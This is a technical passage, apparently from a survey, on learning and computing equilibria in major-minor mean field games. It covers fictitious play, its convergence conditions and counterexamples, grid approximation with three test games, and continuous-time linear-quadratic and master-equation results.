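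The continuous version breaks both conditions too. If the initial probability of a subsidy is tiny, the share at A after a subsidy is $1-1/\tau$ until it reaches 0.7 at $\tau=\tfrac{10}3$, and then stays there. While the share is between 0.6 and 0.7, both it and the probability of a subsidy are rising and the crowd still has something to gain. The theorem's conclusion also fails, since total exploitability rises from almost 0 to 0.75 before it falls. But from $\tau=2.5$ the major player's best response is always to subsidise, so the argument for a major player whose best response stops changing guarantees convergence.

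A subsidy works by getting the crowd to do something the major player likes, so (c) fails if the major player learns to subsidise while the crowd is still learning to respond. The violation is therefore not specific to these numbers.

The algorithm started at one of the Nash equilibria in which the major player earns only 5. It left only because it computes best responses by solving a Bellman equation after every history. If the minor players had kept their old policy after a subsidy that nobody offered, play would have stayed at that equilibrium.

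### A game in which play goes round in circles

The theorem would be false if the path conditions were removed. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle in a two-player game with three actions per player, and his example translates into a separable major-minor game.

Three squares, numbered 1 to 3 clockwise, lie in a ring. A celebrity, the major player, and a large crowd of fans choose squares simultaneously. A fan earns 1 for being in the celebrity's square and 0 otherwise. The celebrity earns the share of fans who are one square behind. No transition depends on the crowd, the rewards are separable, and a fan's reward doesn't depend on the other fans, so the minor players' half of (c) holds with zero on the left-hand side. In the only equilibrium, the celebrity and the fans choose each square with probability $\tfrac13$, and each side's expected reward is $\tfrac13$.

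Suppose the current best response of both sides is square 1. The fans have more and more reason to stay, but the average crowd is increasingly in square 1, so the celebrity eventually moves to square 2. The fans stay behind until the celebrity's average favours square 2, and then they all follow. This eventually makes the celebrity move on to square 3, and so on round the ring.

A short calculation shows that this never dies out. Let $V$ be the most a fan can earn against the celebrity's average policy and $V^0$ the most the celebrity can earn against the average crowd. By the envelope theorem, $\tau V$ grows at the rate that the fans' current best response earns against the celebrity's current best response, and likewise for $\tau V^0$ with the roles swapped. At every moment, either the fans are in the celebrity's square and earn 1, or the celebrity is one square ahead and earns 1. So $\tau(V+V^0)$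 grows at rate 1, and $V+V^0$ tends to 1. If exploitability tended to zero, the averages would approach the equilibrium and $V+V^0$ would tend to $\tfrac23$ instead.

The averages therefore keep circling. In one run, each stay in a square lasts about 2.15 times as long as the one before, so the new responses always have enough weight to keep moving the average. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cui and colleagues, since at least one of the path conditions must fail. But separability and monotonicity among the minor players aren't enough to make fictitious play converge in a game with a major player.

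### What is known for games without a major player

Guo and Laurière state that fictitious play is stable in ordinary mean field games that are monotone or have a potential, but that there is no general guarantee. A potential is a single function of the whole crowd's behaviour that rises whenever a small group of players switches to something better for them. In a game with a potential, fictitious play is the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation, which repeatedly finds the best point according to a linear approximation of the function and moves part of the way there.

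A game can have a potential without being monotone. If players choose between two places, A and B, and each earns the share of the crowd at their own place, then half the sum of the squared shares is a potential. Fictitious play converges to everyone at A if it starts with 60% there, and to everyone at B if it starts with 40% at A, so its limit depends on the starting point.

Guo and Laurière study averaging in a similar pair of games, one with crowding and one with herding. Players choose between two actions by a softmax rule, which takes the better action more often but not always. The algorithm puts a constant weight on the newest response. With crowding, it always converges if the weight is small enough. With strong herding, an even split is an equilibrium, but the algorithm moves away from it when started nearby, however small the weight.

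For games with a potential, *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026) relaxes the requirements by averaging the players' actions rather than the crowds they produce. If one plan is to walk left and another is to walk right at the same speed, the average plan is to stand still, whereas the average crowd has half the people on each side. Fictitious play then converges without monotonicity or separated costs, even under common noise, where it converges in a suitably weak sense. Meynard believes this is the first proof for general mean field games in which the crowd and a player's own action can enter the cost together. The proof requires each player's cost to be convex in position and action, and Meynard could not remove the condition on position.

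Games in which players only choose when to stop are harder, because a large group may leave all at once, which changes the crowd abruptly. In *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) let players randomise their stopping time and add a bonus for doing so. They prove that fictitious play converges under Lasry–Lions monotonicity and, with a different version of the algorithm, under supermodularity. Supermodularity roughly means that players want to move in the same direction as the others, as depositors do in a bank run.

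The convergence rate depends on the weight each round gives to the newest response. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) summarises the known results.

For games with a potential, a weight of $p/(\ell+p)$ in round $\ell$ gives an error of order $\ell^{-p}$. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* cites a more recent proof of the same rate for games without a potential. The best weight depends on the local convexity of the players' costs.

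In the continuous-time proof, if the averages move towards the best responses $p$ times as fast, the same argument gives a rate of $\tau^{-p}$. This has no drawback in continuous time because it only reparametrizes time. In separate rounds, larger weights make the averages overshoot, as the share at A did when it went from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac34$.

For games with finitely many players in continuous time, *Convergence of fictitious play for fully coupled FBSDEs* (2026) proves a much faster rate under its own assumptions. The error after $m$ rounds is at most $CK^m$ with $K<1$, so each round reduces the bound by a fixed percentage.

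None of these results covers a major player who acts. Meynard's comes closest, because it allows common noise. Extending them with a potential would require a single function that increases whenever some minor players or the major player improve their own rewards. The celebrity and the fans have no such function, because a series of such improvements takes them around the ring and back to where they started.

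## Computing an equilibrium: a grid over populations and three test games

The convergence proof uses policies that depend on the major player's whole history, and there are far too many histories to compute with. In one of Cui and colleagues' test games, the major player has two states and two actions, and the game lasts 300 steps. That gives $4^{300}$, or about $10^{180}$, histories, and the exact algorithm needs a table row for each. Their experiments therefore use a simplified algorithm.

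### Rounding the crowd to a grid

In the simplified algorithm, a policy depends only on the time, the major player's current state, the current mean field and, for a minor player, its own current state. Players need less information than in the earlier algorithm of Perrin and colleagues for common noise, where they have to know the noise itself.

The mean field still takes infinitely many values, so Cui and colleagues round it. They divide the set of all distributions into finitely many cells, small enough that any two distributions in a cell are less than $\delta$ apart, and pick one representative from each cell. Let $[\mu]$ be the representative of the cell that contains $\mu$. In the rounded game, whenever the mean field would move to $\mu$, it moves to $[\mu]$ instead.

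Both players then face finite decision problems. Let $\hat V^0_t(x^0,\nu)$ be the largest total that the major player can still expect in the rounded game when its state is $x^0$ and the crowd is at the representative $\nu$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$\hat V^0_t(x^0,\nu)=\max_{u^0}\Big\{r^0(x^0,u^0,\nu)+\mathbb E\,\hat V^0_{t+1}\big(x^{0\prime},[\mu']\big)\Big\},$$

where $\mu'=T^\pi_t(x^0,u^0,\nu)$ is the crowd's next distribution. The computer works from the last step to the first and fills in a table with the value of every action, which is the expression in braces. The minor player's table works the same way, with the player's own state and action as extra entries and an average over the major player's current action.

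Each round of the algorithm has two steps.

1. Compute both tables against the current average policies $\bar\pi_n$ and $\bar\pi^0_n$, and read off a best response $\pi_{n+1}$ for the minor players and $\pi^0_{n+1}$ for the major player.
2. Mix the best responses into the averages:

$$\bar\pi_{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\pi_n+\frac1{n+1}\,\pi_{n+1},\qquad \bar\pi^0_{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\pi^0_n+\frac1{n+1}\,\pi^0_{n+1}.$$

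The second step averages the action probabilities with the same weights in every row of the table. The convergence proof requires an average weighted by crowd shares, so the theorem does not cover this algorithm, even for a game that meets every assumption.

Using a plain average does no harm if the algorithm converges. An action that keeps a positive weight in the average must have been a best response infinitely often, so, apart from rounding, it is still a best response in the limit. But the proof that the algorithm converges no longer applies with a plain average.

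### How large the rounding error is

Cui and colleagues prove that the values and exploitabilities in the rounded game differ from the exact ones by $O(\delta)$. The proof works backwards in time. At the last step, rounding moves the crowd by less than $\delta$, which changes the reward by at most a constant times $\delta$. Each earlier step adds similar errors in the reward and transition probabilities, and also passes on the error in the crowd's next position, which the operator $T^\pi$ can multiply by up to its Lipschitz constant $L_T$.

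These factors multiply, as they do in the bound for the finite game. Since $L_T$ is at least 8 with two minor states and two actions, the constant in front of $\delta$ can exceed $10^{270}$ after 300 steps. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as the grid becomes finer, but the bound is too large to help in choosing a grid.

The theorem also assumes Lipschitz policies, so it does not strictly apply to the algorithm's policies, which jump at the edges of the cells.

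Cui and colleagues define an equilibrium of the rounded game but do not prove that one exists, and the following example, which is not from their paper, shows that it may not. Suppose each minor player picks one of two places, A or B, and receives minus the share of players who pick the same place. Suppose also that the grid has only two points, "everyone at A" and "everyone at B". If fewer than half go to A, the population is rounded to "everyone at B", so every player prefers A. If half or more go to A, it is rounded to "everyone at A", so every player prefers B. No split is therefore an equilibrium. On a finer grid the same thing can happen within a single cell, and then the most a player can gain by switching is of order $\delta$.

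### What the grid costs

If all shares are multiples of $1/120$, the number of grid points for $d$ minor states is the binomial coefficient $\binom{120+d-1}{d-1}$.

| Minor states | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 7,381 |
| 10 | about $2\times10^{13}$ |

With two minor states, $\delta$ is about $2/120$, because moving a share of $1/120$ changes the shares of both states. In the 300-step game, the minor players' table has 290,400 entries, one for each combination of 300 times, 121 crowds, two major states, two minor states and two actions. That is small enough for a computer to recompute many times. With ten minor states, storing one number per grid point for a single time step would take about 160 terabytes. All three test games have two minor states.

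### Three test games

The first game is an epidemic of the SIS type, in which people go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. At each step a susceptible person decides whether to take precautions, which fully protect for that step. The government's state is the season, in which the disease spreads either easily or less easily, and its action is to force precautions or not. The chance that a susceptible person without precautions falls ill at a given step is

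$$0.08\,m\,\big(0.5+[\text{high season}]+[\text{no force}]\big),$$

where $m$ is the infected share and each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 20% infected, this is 0.8% in the low season under force and 4% in the high season without it. An infected person recovers with probability 0.02 per step, and the season changes with probability 0.04, whatever anyone does.

Being infected lowers a person's reward by 0.75 per step. Taking precautions lowers it by 0.25, or by 0.75 if the government uses force. Force doesn't compel anyone to take precautions. It lowers the risk for people who take none and triples the reduction in reward for people who do, which is odd for a measure meant to encourage precautions and may be a misprint. The government loses $2m$ per step, and a further $0.5-m$ if it uses force. The game starts with 20% of people infected and runs for 300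 steps.

In the second game, a caterer serves guests at two buffets. A guest who tries to change buffets incurs a penalty of 1 and succeeds with probability 0.14 per step. Each buffet has a food level from 0 to 4, so the caterer has 25 states. At each step the caterer chooses one buffet to refill, which raises its level by one with probability 0.18. A buffet loses a level with probability 0.2 times the share of guests there. A guest's reward is 0.75 per level of food at their buffet, minus 0.5 times the share of guests there. The caterer's reward is higher when both buffets are full and have similar food levels. All guests start at the same buffet, and the game has 100 steps.

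In the third game, two companies sell competing subscriptions. Consumers are the minor players and a regulator is the major player. The regulator's state determines which company advertises more aggressively, and it changes with probability 0.015 per step regardless of what anyone does. The regulator sets the price of advertising, which can favour either company or neither.

Consumers of the less advertised product may switch to the other one. When the companies differ only in that one is more aggressive, these consumers switch with probability 0.18 per step if they are open to change and 0.03 if they are not. Being open reduces a consumer's reward by 1 per step, and being closed reduces it by 0.75. A consumer's reward also includes the market share of their own product minus that of the other, plus the advertising level of their own product. The regulator's reward falls by the gap between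 the two market shares and rises by 0.1 whenever it favours a company. This game also has 100 steps.

### What the experiments showed

Cui and colleagues compare fictitious play with repeated best response, which replaces both policies with the newest best responses in every round. Repeated best response usually ran into cycles in which exploitability fluctuated without settling. Fictitious play brought exploitability far lower for both kinds of player in all three games, with the smoothest decline in the buffet game, where it fell in every round. Starting from different initial policies made little difference, but this is a weak test because the averaging formula gives the initial policy zero weight in the first round, so it matters only through the first best response.

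They also varied the grid. The payoffs settled well before the finest grid, and the later experiments use 120 bins. With this grid, they simulated games in which finitely many minor players used the learned policies, with 1,000 runs (5,000 for the buffet). As the number of players grew, the average payoffs quickly approached the values computed on the grid, up to a small error. The experiments took about 20,000 core hours in total.

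The learned behaviour is plausible. In the epidemic, people take precautions when enough others are infected. The government acts mostly in the low season, because in the high season the risk alone leads people to protect themselves. Infections rise towards the end because illness after the last step is not penalised. This rise disappears in a version with no final step.

Guests change buffets only if the other one has clearly more food. Switching takes about seven attempts on average, and each attempt lowers the guest's reward by 1. An extra level of food adds 0.75 per step, so a lead of one level would have to last about ten steps to make up for the move. In the advertising game, consumers quickly settle into a pattern that depends mainly on which company is more aggressive.

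### Which assumptions the games meet

None of the games satisfies all the conditions of the convergence theorem.

| Condition | Epidemic | Buffet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Transitions ignore the crowd | No: infection risk rises with the infected share | No: food runs out faster where there are more guests | Yes |
| (b) Separable rewards | No: the government's cost of force depends on the infected share | Yes | Nearly: the regulator's current action enters consumers' rewards |
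| (c) Monotone, minor players | Yes, as their rewards contain no crowd term | Yes: crowding is a cost | No: consumers gain from belonging to the larger group |
| (c) Path condition, major player | Not defined, because the reward does not separate | Yes: the crowd is absent from the caterer's reward | Unknown |
| (d) Path condition, minor players | Unknown | No, according to Cui and colleagues | Unknown |

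Cui and colleagues write that the buffet game meets every condition except (d), but their rule for the food also violates (a), because the caterer's next state depends on where the guests stand.

The advertising game violates monotonicity because it contains a bandwagon effect. If the first product has market share $q$ in one crowd and $q'$ in another, the Lasry–Lions sum is $4(q-q')^2$, which is positive whenever the crowds differ.

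The experiments therefore show, as the subsidy example did, that fictitious play can work without these conditions. They do not test the theorem. Cui and colleagues present the steady decline in the buffet game as an instance of the theorem, but the proof starts by splitting the probability of a history into two factors, and this step fails when the food depends on the guests. A test of the theorem would start with a game that satisfies every condition and then break the conditions one at a time.

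It is also hard to generalise from games this small. With two minor states, a single number describes the minor population. The celebrity-and-fans game, in which fictitious play cycles forever, has three squares, and these experiments give no evidence that the algorithm would do better there.

The reported exploitability is also for the rounded game, and the rounding could matter. Suppose, with the epidemic's parameters, that 20% are infected and everyone else takes precautions. Recoveries lower the infected share by 0.004 in one step, to 0.196. The grid points are about 0.0083 apart, so if the game rounds to the nearest one, the share returns to 0.2. In the rounded game this epidemic would never recede, however careful people were. The definition of the grid leaves the choice of representatives open, and other choices would distort other movements.

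The simulations with individual players are not subject to this distortion, because people in them recover as they should. Their agreement with the grid suggests that rounding had little effect on payoffs along the paths that players followed. But the simulations only measured payoffs when players keep to the learned policies. They did not measure how much a government or a guest could gain by deviating, which determines whether the policies form an equilibrium.

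Cui and colleagues also point out that fictitious play finds only one equilibrium when a game has several. The advertising game may well have several, since its consumers like to be where the others are.

### Neural networks instead of a grid

Cui and colleagues suggest deep reinforcement learning for games with more minor states. A neural network takes the mean field as a list of numbers and learns from simulated play, so the number of inputs grows with the number of states, but not exponentially. Two recent methods do this for games with common noise.

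Fictitious play needs an average policy, but averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average the policies they represent. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) uses online mirror descent instead. In each round $k$, this method computes the value $Q^k$ of every action under the current policy, without looking for a best response. It then adds up these values over the rounds so far and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp\big(\tfrac1\eta\sum_{i\le k}Q^i\big)$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly play favours the better actions.

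Taken literally, this would require storing every past network. Wu and colleagues avoid it by training a single network on the sum $\tilde Q^k=Q^k+\eta\ln\pi^{k-1}$. Since $\pi^{k-1}$ is itself proportional to the exponential of the earlier sum,

$$\exp\big(\tilde Q^k/\eta\big)=\pi^{k-1}\exp\big(Q^k/\eta\big)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\tfrac1\eta\sum_{i\le k}Q^i\Big),$$

so the latest policy already contains everything the method needs to know about the past.

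Wu and colleagues compared mirror descent with a neural version of fictitious play that also takes the mean field as input, training both on several starting distributions. After 200 rounds, exploitability in a game set on a beach with a bar was 22 for mirror descent and 40 for fictitious play. In a game where players spread out over four connected rooms, it was 60 for mirror descent and 73 for fictitious play. Networks without the mean field as input did much worse in both games. They did better only in a game where players move towards the average position, because the equilibrium policy hardly depends on the mean field. Wu and colleagues leave a convergence proof to future work.

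Exact dynamic programming has too many histories to consider, because it must cover every path the common noise might take. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives very noisy estimates because it samples everything, including each player's own moves. The method in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) samples only the common noise. Along each sampled path, it computes the crowd's movement exactly and works backwards to get the exact expected reward from every individual state. This requires a known transition rule and a small set of individual states, as in the models of Cui and colleagues.

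The players see only a public signal, such as prices, rather than the whole crowd. Because everyone sees the same signal, one recurrent network (a network with a memory) can summarise its history for all players at once. The method learned about ten times faster than ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, including a model of households that save and consume. In a game set on a beach whose bar may close halfway through, players with memory moved away shortly before the possible closing time, while most players without memory did not.

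Wibault and colleagues have no proof that their method converges, and they name games with a major player as future work. They suggest treating the major player's behaviour as part of the common noise. That would work for the minor players, but the major player needs a different calculation. When the method improves a policy, it ignores the policy's effect on the crowd's movement, which is correct only for a player too small to move the crowd. A government or a caterer often acts mainly to move the crowd.

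### When everyone shares one objective

The problem becomes much easier if the major player and the crowd share a single reward $r(x^0,u^0,\mu)$. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Fabian and colleagues, 2023) studies this cooperative case, with the same transition rules as in the game. In one of its examples, the major player is a truck and the minor players are the swarm of delivery drones it carries.

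With one objective there is no equilibrium to find. A single planner chooses the major player's action $u^0$ and a rule $h$ that gives each minor player's action probabilities in each state. The value of a situation satisfies

$$V(x^0,\mu)=\max_{u^0,\,h}\Big\{r(x^0,u^0,\mu)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(x^{0\prime},\mu')\Big\},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts future rewards and the next crowd $\mu'$ depends on both $u^0$ and $h$. In a game, by contrast, a minor player takes $\mu'$ as given. Under Lipschitz conditions on the rewards and transitions, an optimal policy always exists and can be the same at every step. Existence is much harder to establish for major-minor equilibria.

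The planner's solution can be far from an equilibrium. In the subsidy game, the major player earns ten times the share of minor players at place A, minus the cost of a subsidy. If everyone pursued that objective, all the minor players would go to A without a subsidy, and the payoff would be 10. In the actual game, the minor players dislike crowding, and the major player gets at most 6.

To solve the planner's problem, Cui, Fabian and colleagues train a neural network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. The network receives the major player's state and a histogram of the crowd, usually with 49 bins. A grid over such histograms with a resolution of $1/120$ would have more than $10^{42}$ points. The network outputs the major player's action and one rule from which each minor player draws its own action. Cui and colleagues prove that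 learning from a simulation with many minor players approximates learning in the mean field limit.

This design also makes it easier to learn which actions were good. If 300 drones share one reward, any single drone's action barely affects it, whereas a change in the common rule affects all the drones at once.

They compared the method with two standard ones, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO. In both, the minor players share a network trained on the experience of all of them, but each chooses its own action. Multi-agent PPO also uses a central evaluation during training. The scores below are for 20 minor players, and higher is better.

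| Task | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO | Mean field PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover two moving clusters | −43.9 | −26.0 | −22.2 |
| Keep formation around a moving leader | −51.1 | −101.1 | −63.9 |
| Stay near a moving bar, avoid crowds | −350.3 | −342.9 | −303.5 |
| Collect goods and unload at a truck | 735.3 | 803.9 | 1479.4 |
| Push a large object to a target | −27.1 | −26.7 | −31.3 |

The mean field method is best in three of the five tasks, by a wide margin in the delivery task. The comparison may favour it somewhat, because all the methods used the settings chosen for it, and these made the standard methods less stable. Its main disadvantage is that all minor players in the same bin follow the same rule, which is probably too coarse for some tasks. The experiments took about 300,000 core hours, 15 times as many as those for the three games on the grid.

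### Smoothing the major player's choice

In games where the major player has its own aims, one obstacle is that its best response can jump. *Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping* removes the jumps to prove that an equilibrium exists. Its minor players decide only when to stop, while the major player can either stop or choose among actions at every step.

The fixed-point argument requires convex sets of responses, and convexity can fail when the major player has several equally good policies. The paper therefore adds a weight $\lambda$ times the entropy of the major player's choice as a bonus for randomising. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. The major player's best policy is then unique and picks each action $u^0$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(u^0)/\lambda)$, where $Q(u^0)$ is the action's value. If two actions have values 1.0 and 0.9, the better one has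 probability 73% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 99.995% at $\lambda=0.01$.

The minor players get no bonus. Instead, the proof describes a minor player's plan by the probabilities of still being active, or of stopping, in each state at each time. The expected reward and the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so the best plans solve a linear programme and form a convex set. A fixed-point theorem then gives an equilibrium for every positive $\lambda$. Along some sequence of $\lambda$ going to zero, these equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The paper extends the argument to games in which the minor players choose actions at every step, proving existence for a class of major-minor games close to that of Cui and colleagues.

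The proof does not provide a practical algorithm because its policies depend on the whole path of the major player's state, and with two states and 300 steps there are about $10^{90}$ paths. The bonus could still be useful on a grid. It would make the major player's response change gradually as the crowd changes, apart from small steps due to rounding, and a similar bonus for the minor players would do the same for theirs. The guarantee for finite games requires such gradual changes. But the algorithm would then compute an equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which players are rewarded for randomising.

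## Continuous time: linear-quadratic models, additive costs and noise

In continuous-time models, players control their positions, which are also subject to random shocks. The separable form appears there as additive costs. Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs do not need this form, nor do games that satisfy a different kind of monotonicity. In the continuous-time literature, players minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, so inequalities such as monotonicity change direction.

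### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Huang's original linear-quadratic model had an infinite horizon, and Nourian and Huang later adapted it to a finite one. A one-dimensional example, much simpler than theirs, shows how such models work. A major player at position $x^0$ and minor players at positions $x$ move along a line:

$$dx^0=u^0\,dt+\sigma_0\,dW^0,\qquad dx=u\,dt+\sigma\,dW.$$

The $dW$ terms are random shocks, separate for each player. The major player wants to be near the crowd's average position $m$ and pays $\tfrac12(x^0-m)^2+\tfrac12(u^0)^2$ per unit of time. A minor player wants to be near the major player and pays $\tfrac12(x-x^0)^2+\tfrac12u^2$. The equilibrium strategies are linear:

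$$u^0=-\alpha\,(x^0-m),\qquad u=\beta\,(x^0-m)-p\,(x-m).$$

The major player walks towards the crowd at rate $\alpha$, the crowd walks towards the major player at rate $\beta$, and a minor player who has strayed returns to the average at rate $p$. The rates are zero at the final time, because effort no longer pays off, and three equations determine them backwards from there:

$$-\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=1-\alpha^2-2\alpha\beta,\qquad-\frac{d\beta}{dt}=1-\beta^2-\alpha\beta,\qquad-\frac{dp}{dt}=1-p^2.$$

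The first is the major player's Bellman equation, and its last term comes from the crowd closing part of the gap by itself. The other two come from a minor player's problem. Far from the end, the rates settle at $\alpha\approx0.49$, $\beta\approx0.79$ and $p=1$. If the major player took the crowd's path as given, the first equation would have $\alpha\beta$ in place of $2\alpha\beta$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would both be 0.71. A major player who knows that the crowd will follow leaves more of the movement to the crowd.

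Players need to know only the crowd's average position, because all movements are linear in the positions and the average movement therefore depends only on the average position. This makes separability unnecessary. Suppose the crowd pulls each minor player towards its average, which adds $m-x$ to the player's drift. In discrete time, part (a) of Cui and colleagues' assumption would forbid this. Here it adds $-\beta$ to the right-hand side of the second equation and $-2p$ to that of the third, and the long-run rates become $\alpha\approx0.63$ and $\beta\approx0.47$. Leaving the crowd is now harder, so the minor players respond less and the major player has to walk more. A product such as $u\,m$ in the costs, which part (b) forbids, would also change only the coefficients.

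Neither $\sigma_0$ nor $\sigma$ appears in the equations. Noise makes the game more expensive but leaves the strategies as they are.

In versions with partial observation, the minor players see the major player's position $x^0$ only through noisy measurements. Their strategies are still linear, but they use an estimate of $x^0$ from a Kalman filter (the standard recursive estimator for linear systems) in place of $x^0$. If the major player can't see its own position exactly, it also acts on an estimate, and the minor players have to estimate the major player's estimate.

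In risk-sensitive versions, a player minimises $\tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb E\,e^{\theta\times\text{cost}}$, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If the major player does this, its equation gains the term $+\theta\sigma_0^2\alpha^2$, so $\alpha$ now depends on the noise. When $\theta\sigma_0^2$ is above 2, $\alpha$ becomes infinite at a finite time before the end, and longer games have no equilibrium of this form.

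The equations can also fail without any concern for risk. Leave out the major player and suppose that each minor player wants to be at $k$ times the average position and pays $\tfrac12(x-km)^2+\tfrac12u^2$. The average then moves towards zero at a rate $\eta$ with

$$-\frac{d\eta}{dt}=1-k-\eta^2.$$

For $k\le1$ this has a solution over any horizon. For $k=2$ the solution is $\eta=-\tan(T-t)$, which becomes infinite when 1.57 units of time remain. Everyone then wants to be twice as far out as the average, so the players keep moving outwards, without limit if the horizon is long enough.

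### Additive costs

Delarue and Mou study games whose costs need not be quadratic. Each player steers its own position, and nothing else enters the movement except noise:

$$dx^0=u^0\,dt+\sigma_0\,dB^0,\qquad dx=u\,dt+dB.$$

A minor player minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[g(x^0_T,x_T,\mu_T)+\int_0^T\big(f_t(x^0_t,x_t,\mu_t)+L(x_t,u_t)\big)\,dt\Big].$$

The major player's cost has the same form, with $g^0(x^0,\mu)$, $f^0_t(x^0,\mu)$ and $L^0(x^0,u^0)$. The effort costs $L$ and $L^0$ are strictly convex in the action. The major player's position affects a minor player only through $f$ and $g$, and the crowd affects the major player only through $f^0$ and $g^0$. This is the separable form in continuous time, but it is stricter than the form Cui and colleagues use, in which the major player can also change how the minor players move.

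Let $V$ be a minor player's minimum expected future cost. At each moment the player chooses $u$ to minimise $L(x,u)+u\cdot\nabla_xV$, where the gradient $\nabla_xV$ gives the rate at which $V$ rises in each direction. The term $f$ does not contain $u$, so it does not affect this choice. With $L=\tfrac12|u|^2$, the best control is $u=-\nabla_xV$, so the player moves in the direction in which $V$ falls fastest and needs no other information. If moving took more effort in a dense crowd, say $\tfrac12(1+\mu(x))|u|^2$, the best control would be $-\nabla_xV/(1+\mu(x))$, and a change in the crowd would alter it directly as well as through $V$.

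The additive form also lets Delarue and Mou impose the Lasry–Lions condition on $f$ and $g$ alone, for every position of the major player. They impose no such condition on the major player's costs.

The minor players move on a torus, which in one dimension is a circle, while the major player moves in ordinary space. Players on a torus cannot drift off to infinity, which makes it easier to find bounds that hold for games of any length. The interaction costs must also be smooth and bounded, so the theorem does not cover the linear-quadratic example.

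### One value function for each kind of player

The path of the crowd is random, so the players' values must depend on where the crowd is. Delarue and Mou use one function $V^0(t,x^0,\mu)$ for the major player and another, $V(t,x^0,x,\mu)$, for a minor player. Two master equations determine them. A master equation is a Bellman equation in which the whole distribution $\mu$ is one of the variables. In one dimension, with effort costs $\tfrac12(u^0)^2$ and $\tfrac12u^2$, they are

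$$\partial_tV^0+\tfrac{\sigma_0^2}2\,\partial^2_{x^0}V^0-\tfrac12(\partial_{x^0}V^0)^2+f^0+\mathcal C V^0=0,$$

$$\partial_tV+\tfrac12\,\partial_x^2V+\tfrac{\sigma_0^2}2\,\partial^2_{x^0}V-\tfrac12(\partial_xV)^2+f-\partial_{x^0}V^0\,\partial_{x^0}V+\mathcal C V=0.$$

At the final time, $V^0=g^0$ and $V=g$. The second derivatives come from the noise, and the squared terms from each player's optimal control. In the second equation, the product $\partial_{x^0}V^0\,\partial_{x^0}V$ accounts for the major player's movement, which a minor player cannot influence.

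The operator $\mathcal C$ describes the movement of the crowd:

$$\mathcal C W=\int\Big(\tfrac12\,\partial_y\partial_\mu W(y)-\partial_\mu W(y)\,\partial_xV(t,x^0,y,\mu)\Big)\,\mu(dy).$$

Here $\partial_\mu W(y)$ measures how $W$ changes if the minor players at $y$ all shift slightly. They shift because of their own noise and because each follows $-\partial_xV$.

In a linear-quadratic game the value functions are quadratic, and the master equations reduce to a few ordinary differential equations. In general the two master equations are coupled. The major player's value $V^0$ depends on how the minor players move, which $V$ determines, and a minor player's value $V$ depends on how the major player moves, which $V^0$ determines.

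Any smooth solution gives an equilibrium. The major player uses $-\partial_{x^0}V^0$ and the minor players use $-\partial_xV$, so the equilibrium is closed-loop. However, the slopes of the value functions may steepen as one works backwards from the final time, until they become infinite. If this happens, strategies jump, and there may be several equilibria or none.

### Why monotone minor players are not enough

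As in discrete time, monotonicity determines the outcome of the game among the minor players only once the major player's behaviour is fixed. A small example, not from the literature, shows how noise affects the remaining problem of determining the major player's behaviour.

A boat sells ice cream on a beach with an east end and a west end. The boat aims at a point $u^0$, at cost $\tfrac12(u^0)^2$, and the wind makes it land at $u^0+\sigma_0Z$, where $Z$ is standard normal. It serves the east end if the landing point is positive and the west end otherwise, and earns the share of bathers at that end. The bathers choose an end before the boat lands. Each bather loses half the share of bathers at their end and gains 1 if the boat serves that end.

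The bathers dislike crowding, so they have exactly one equilibrium for each aim of the boat. The boat also has exactly one best aim for each distribution of bathers. But with light wind, $\sigma_0=0.4$, the game as a whole has three equilibria. If everyone goes east, the boat aims at 0.48 and lands in the east with probability 0.89. A bather in the east then expects $0.89-0.5=0.39$, compared with 0.11 at the empty west end, so everybody stays. By symmetry, everyone going west is also an equilibrium. In the third equilibrium, the bathers split evenly and the boat doesn't steer.

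With a stronger wind, $\sigma_0=1$, steering has less influence on where the boat lands. If everyone goes east, the boat therefore aims at 0.37 and reaches the east end with probability only 0.64. A bather there expects a payoff of about 0.14 but would expect 0.36 in the west, so everyone going east is not an equilibrium. The even split is the only equilibrium whenever $\sigma_0$ is above $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The belief that the boat will go east can be self-fulfilling only if the boat has enough control over where it lands.

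### Short horizons

Over a short horizon, neither the major player nor the crowd can move far, so a change in the major player's plan has little effect on the crowd, and the crowd's reaction has even less effect on the plan. The map from one guess about everyone's behaviour to the next is then a contraction, so iterating it converges to a single solution. For example, the linear-quadratic race outwards has a solution for horizons under 1.57 even without noise.

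Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta were the first to solve the pair of master equations over short horizons, for noise of constant strength. *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) extends this to noise that varies with the players' states and may vanish. Its general theorem starts from the equilibrium written as a forward-backward system like Carmona and Zhu's, in which positions run forward in time and costs or their slopes run backward. If the coefficients have two continuous derivatives, the master equation has exactly one smooth solution on a short enough interval.

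This theorem does not directly cover games with a major player, because the crowd in those games responds to the major player's state, whereas the theorem assumes a crowd that responds to a shared noise. Mou and colleagues therefore solve an auxiliary problem in which the minor players respond to the noise acting on the major player. This problem leads to the same master equations, and they use its solution to construct the equilibrium of the original game. They leave long horizons for the paper's other two kinds of game to companion papers.

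### Strong noise on the major player

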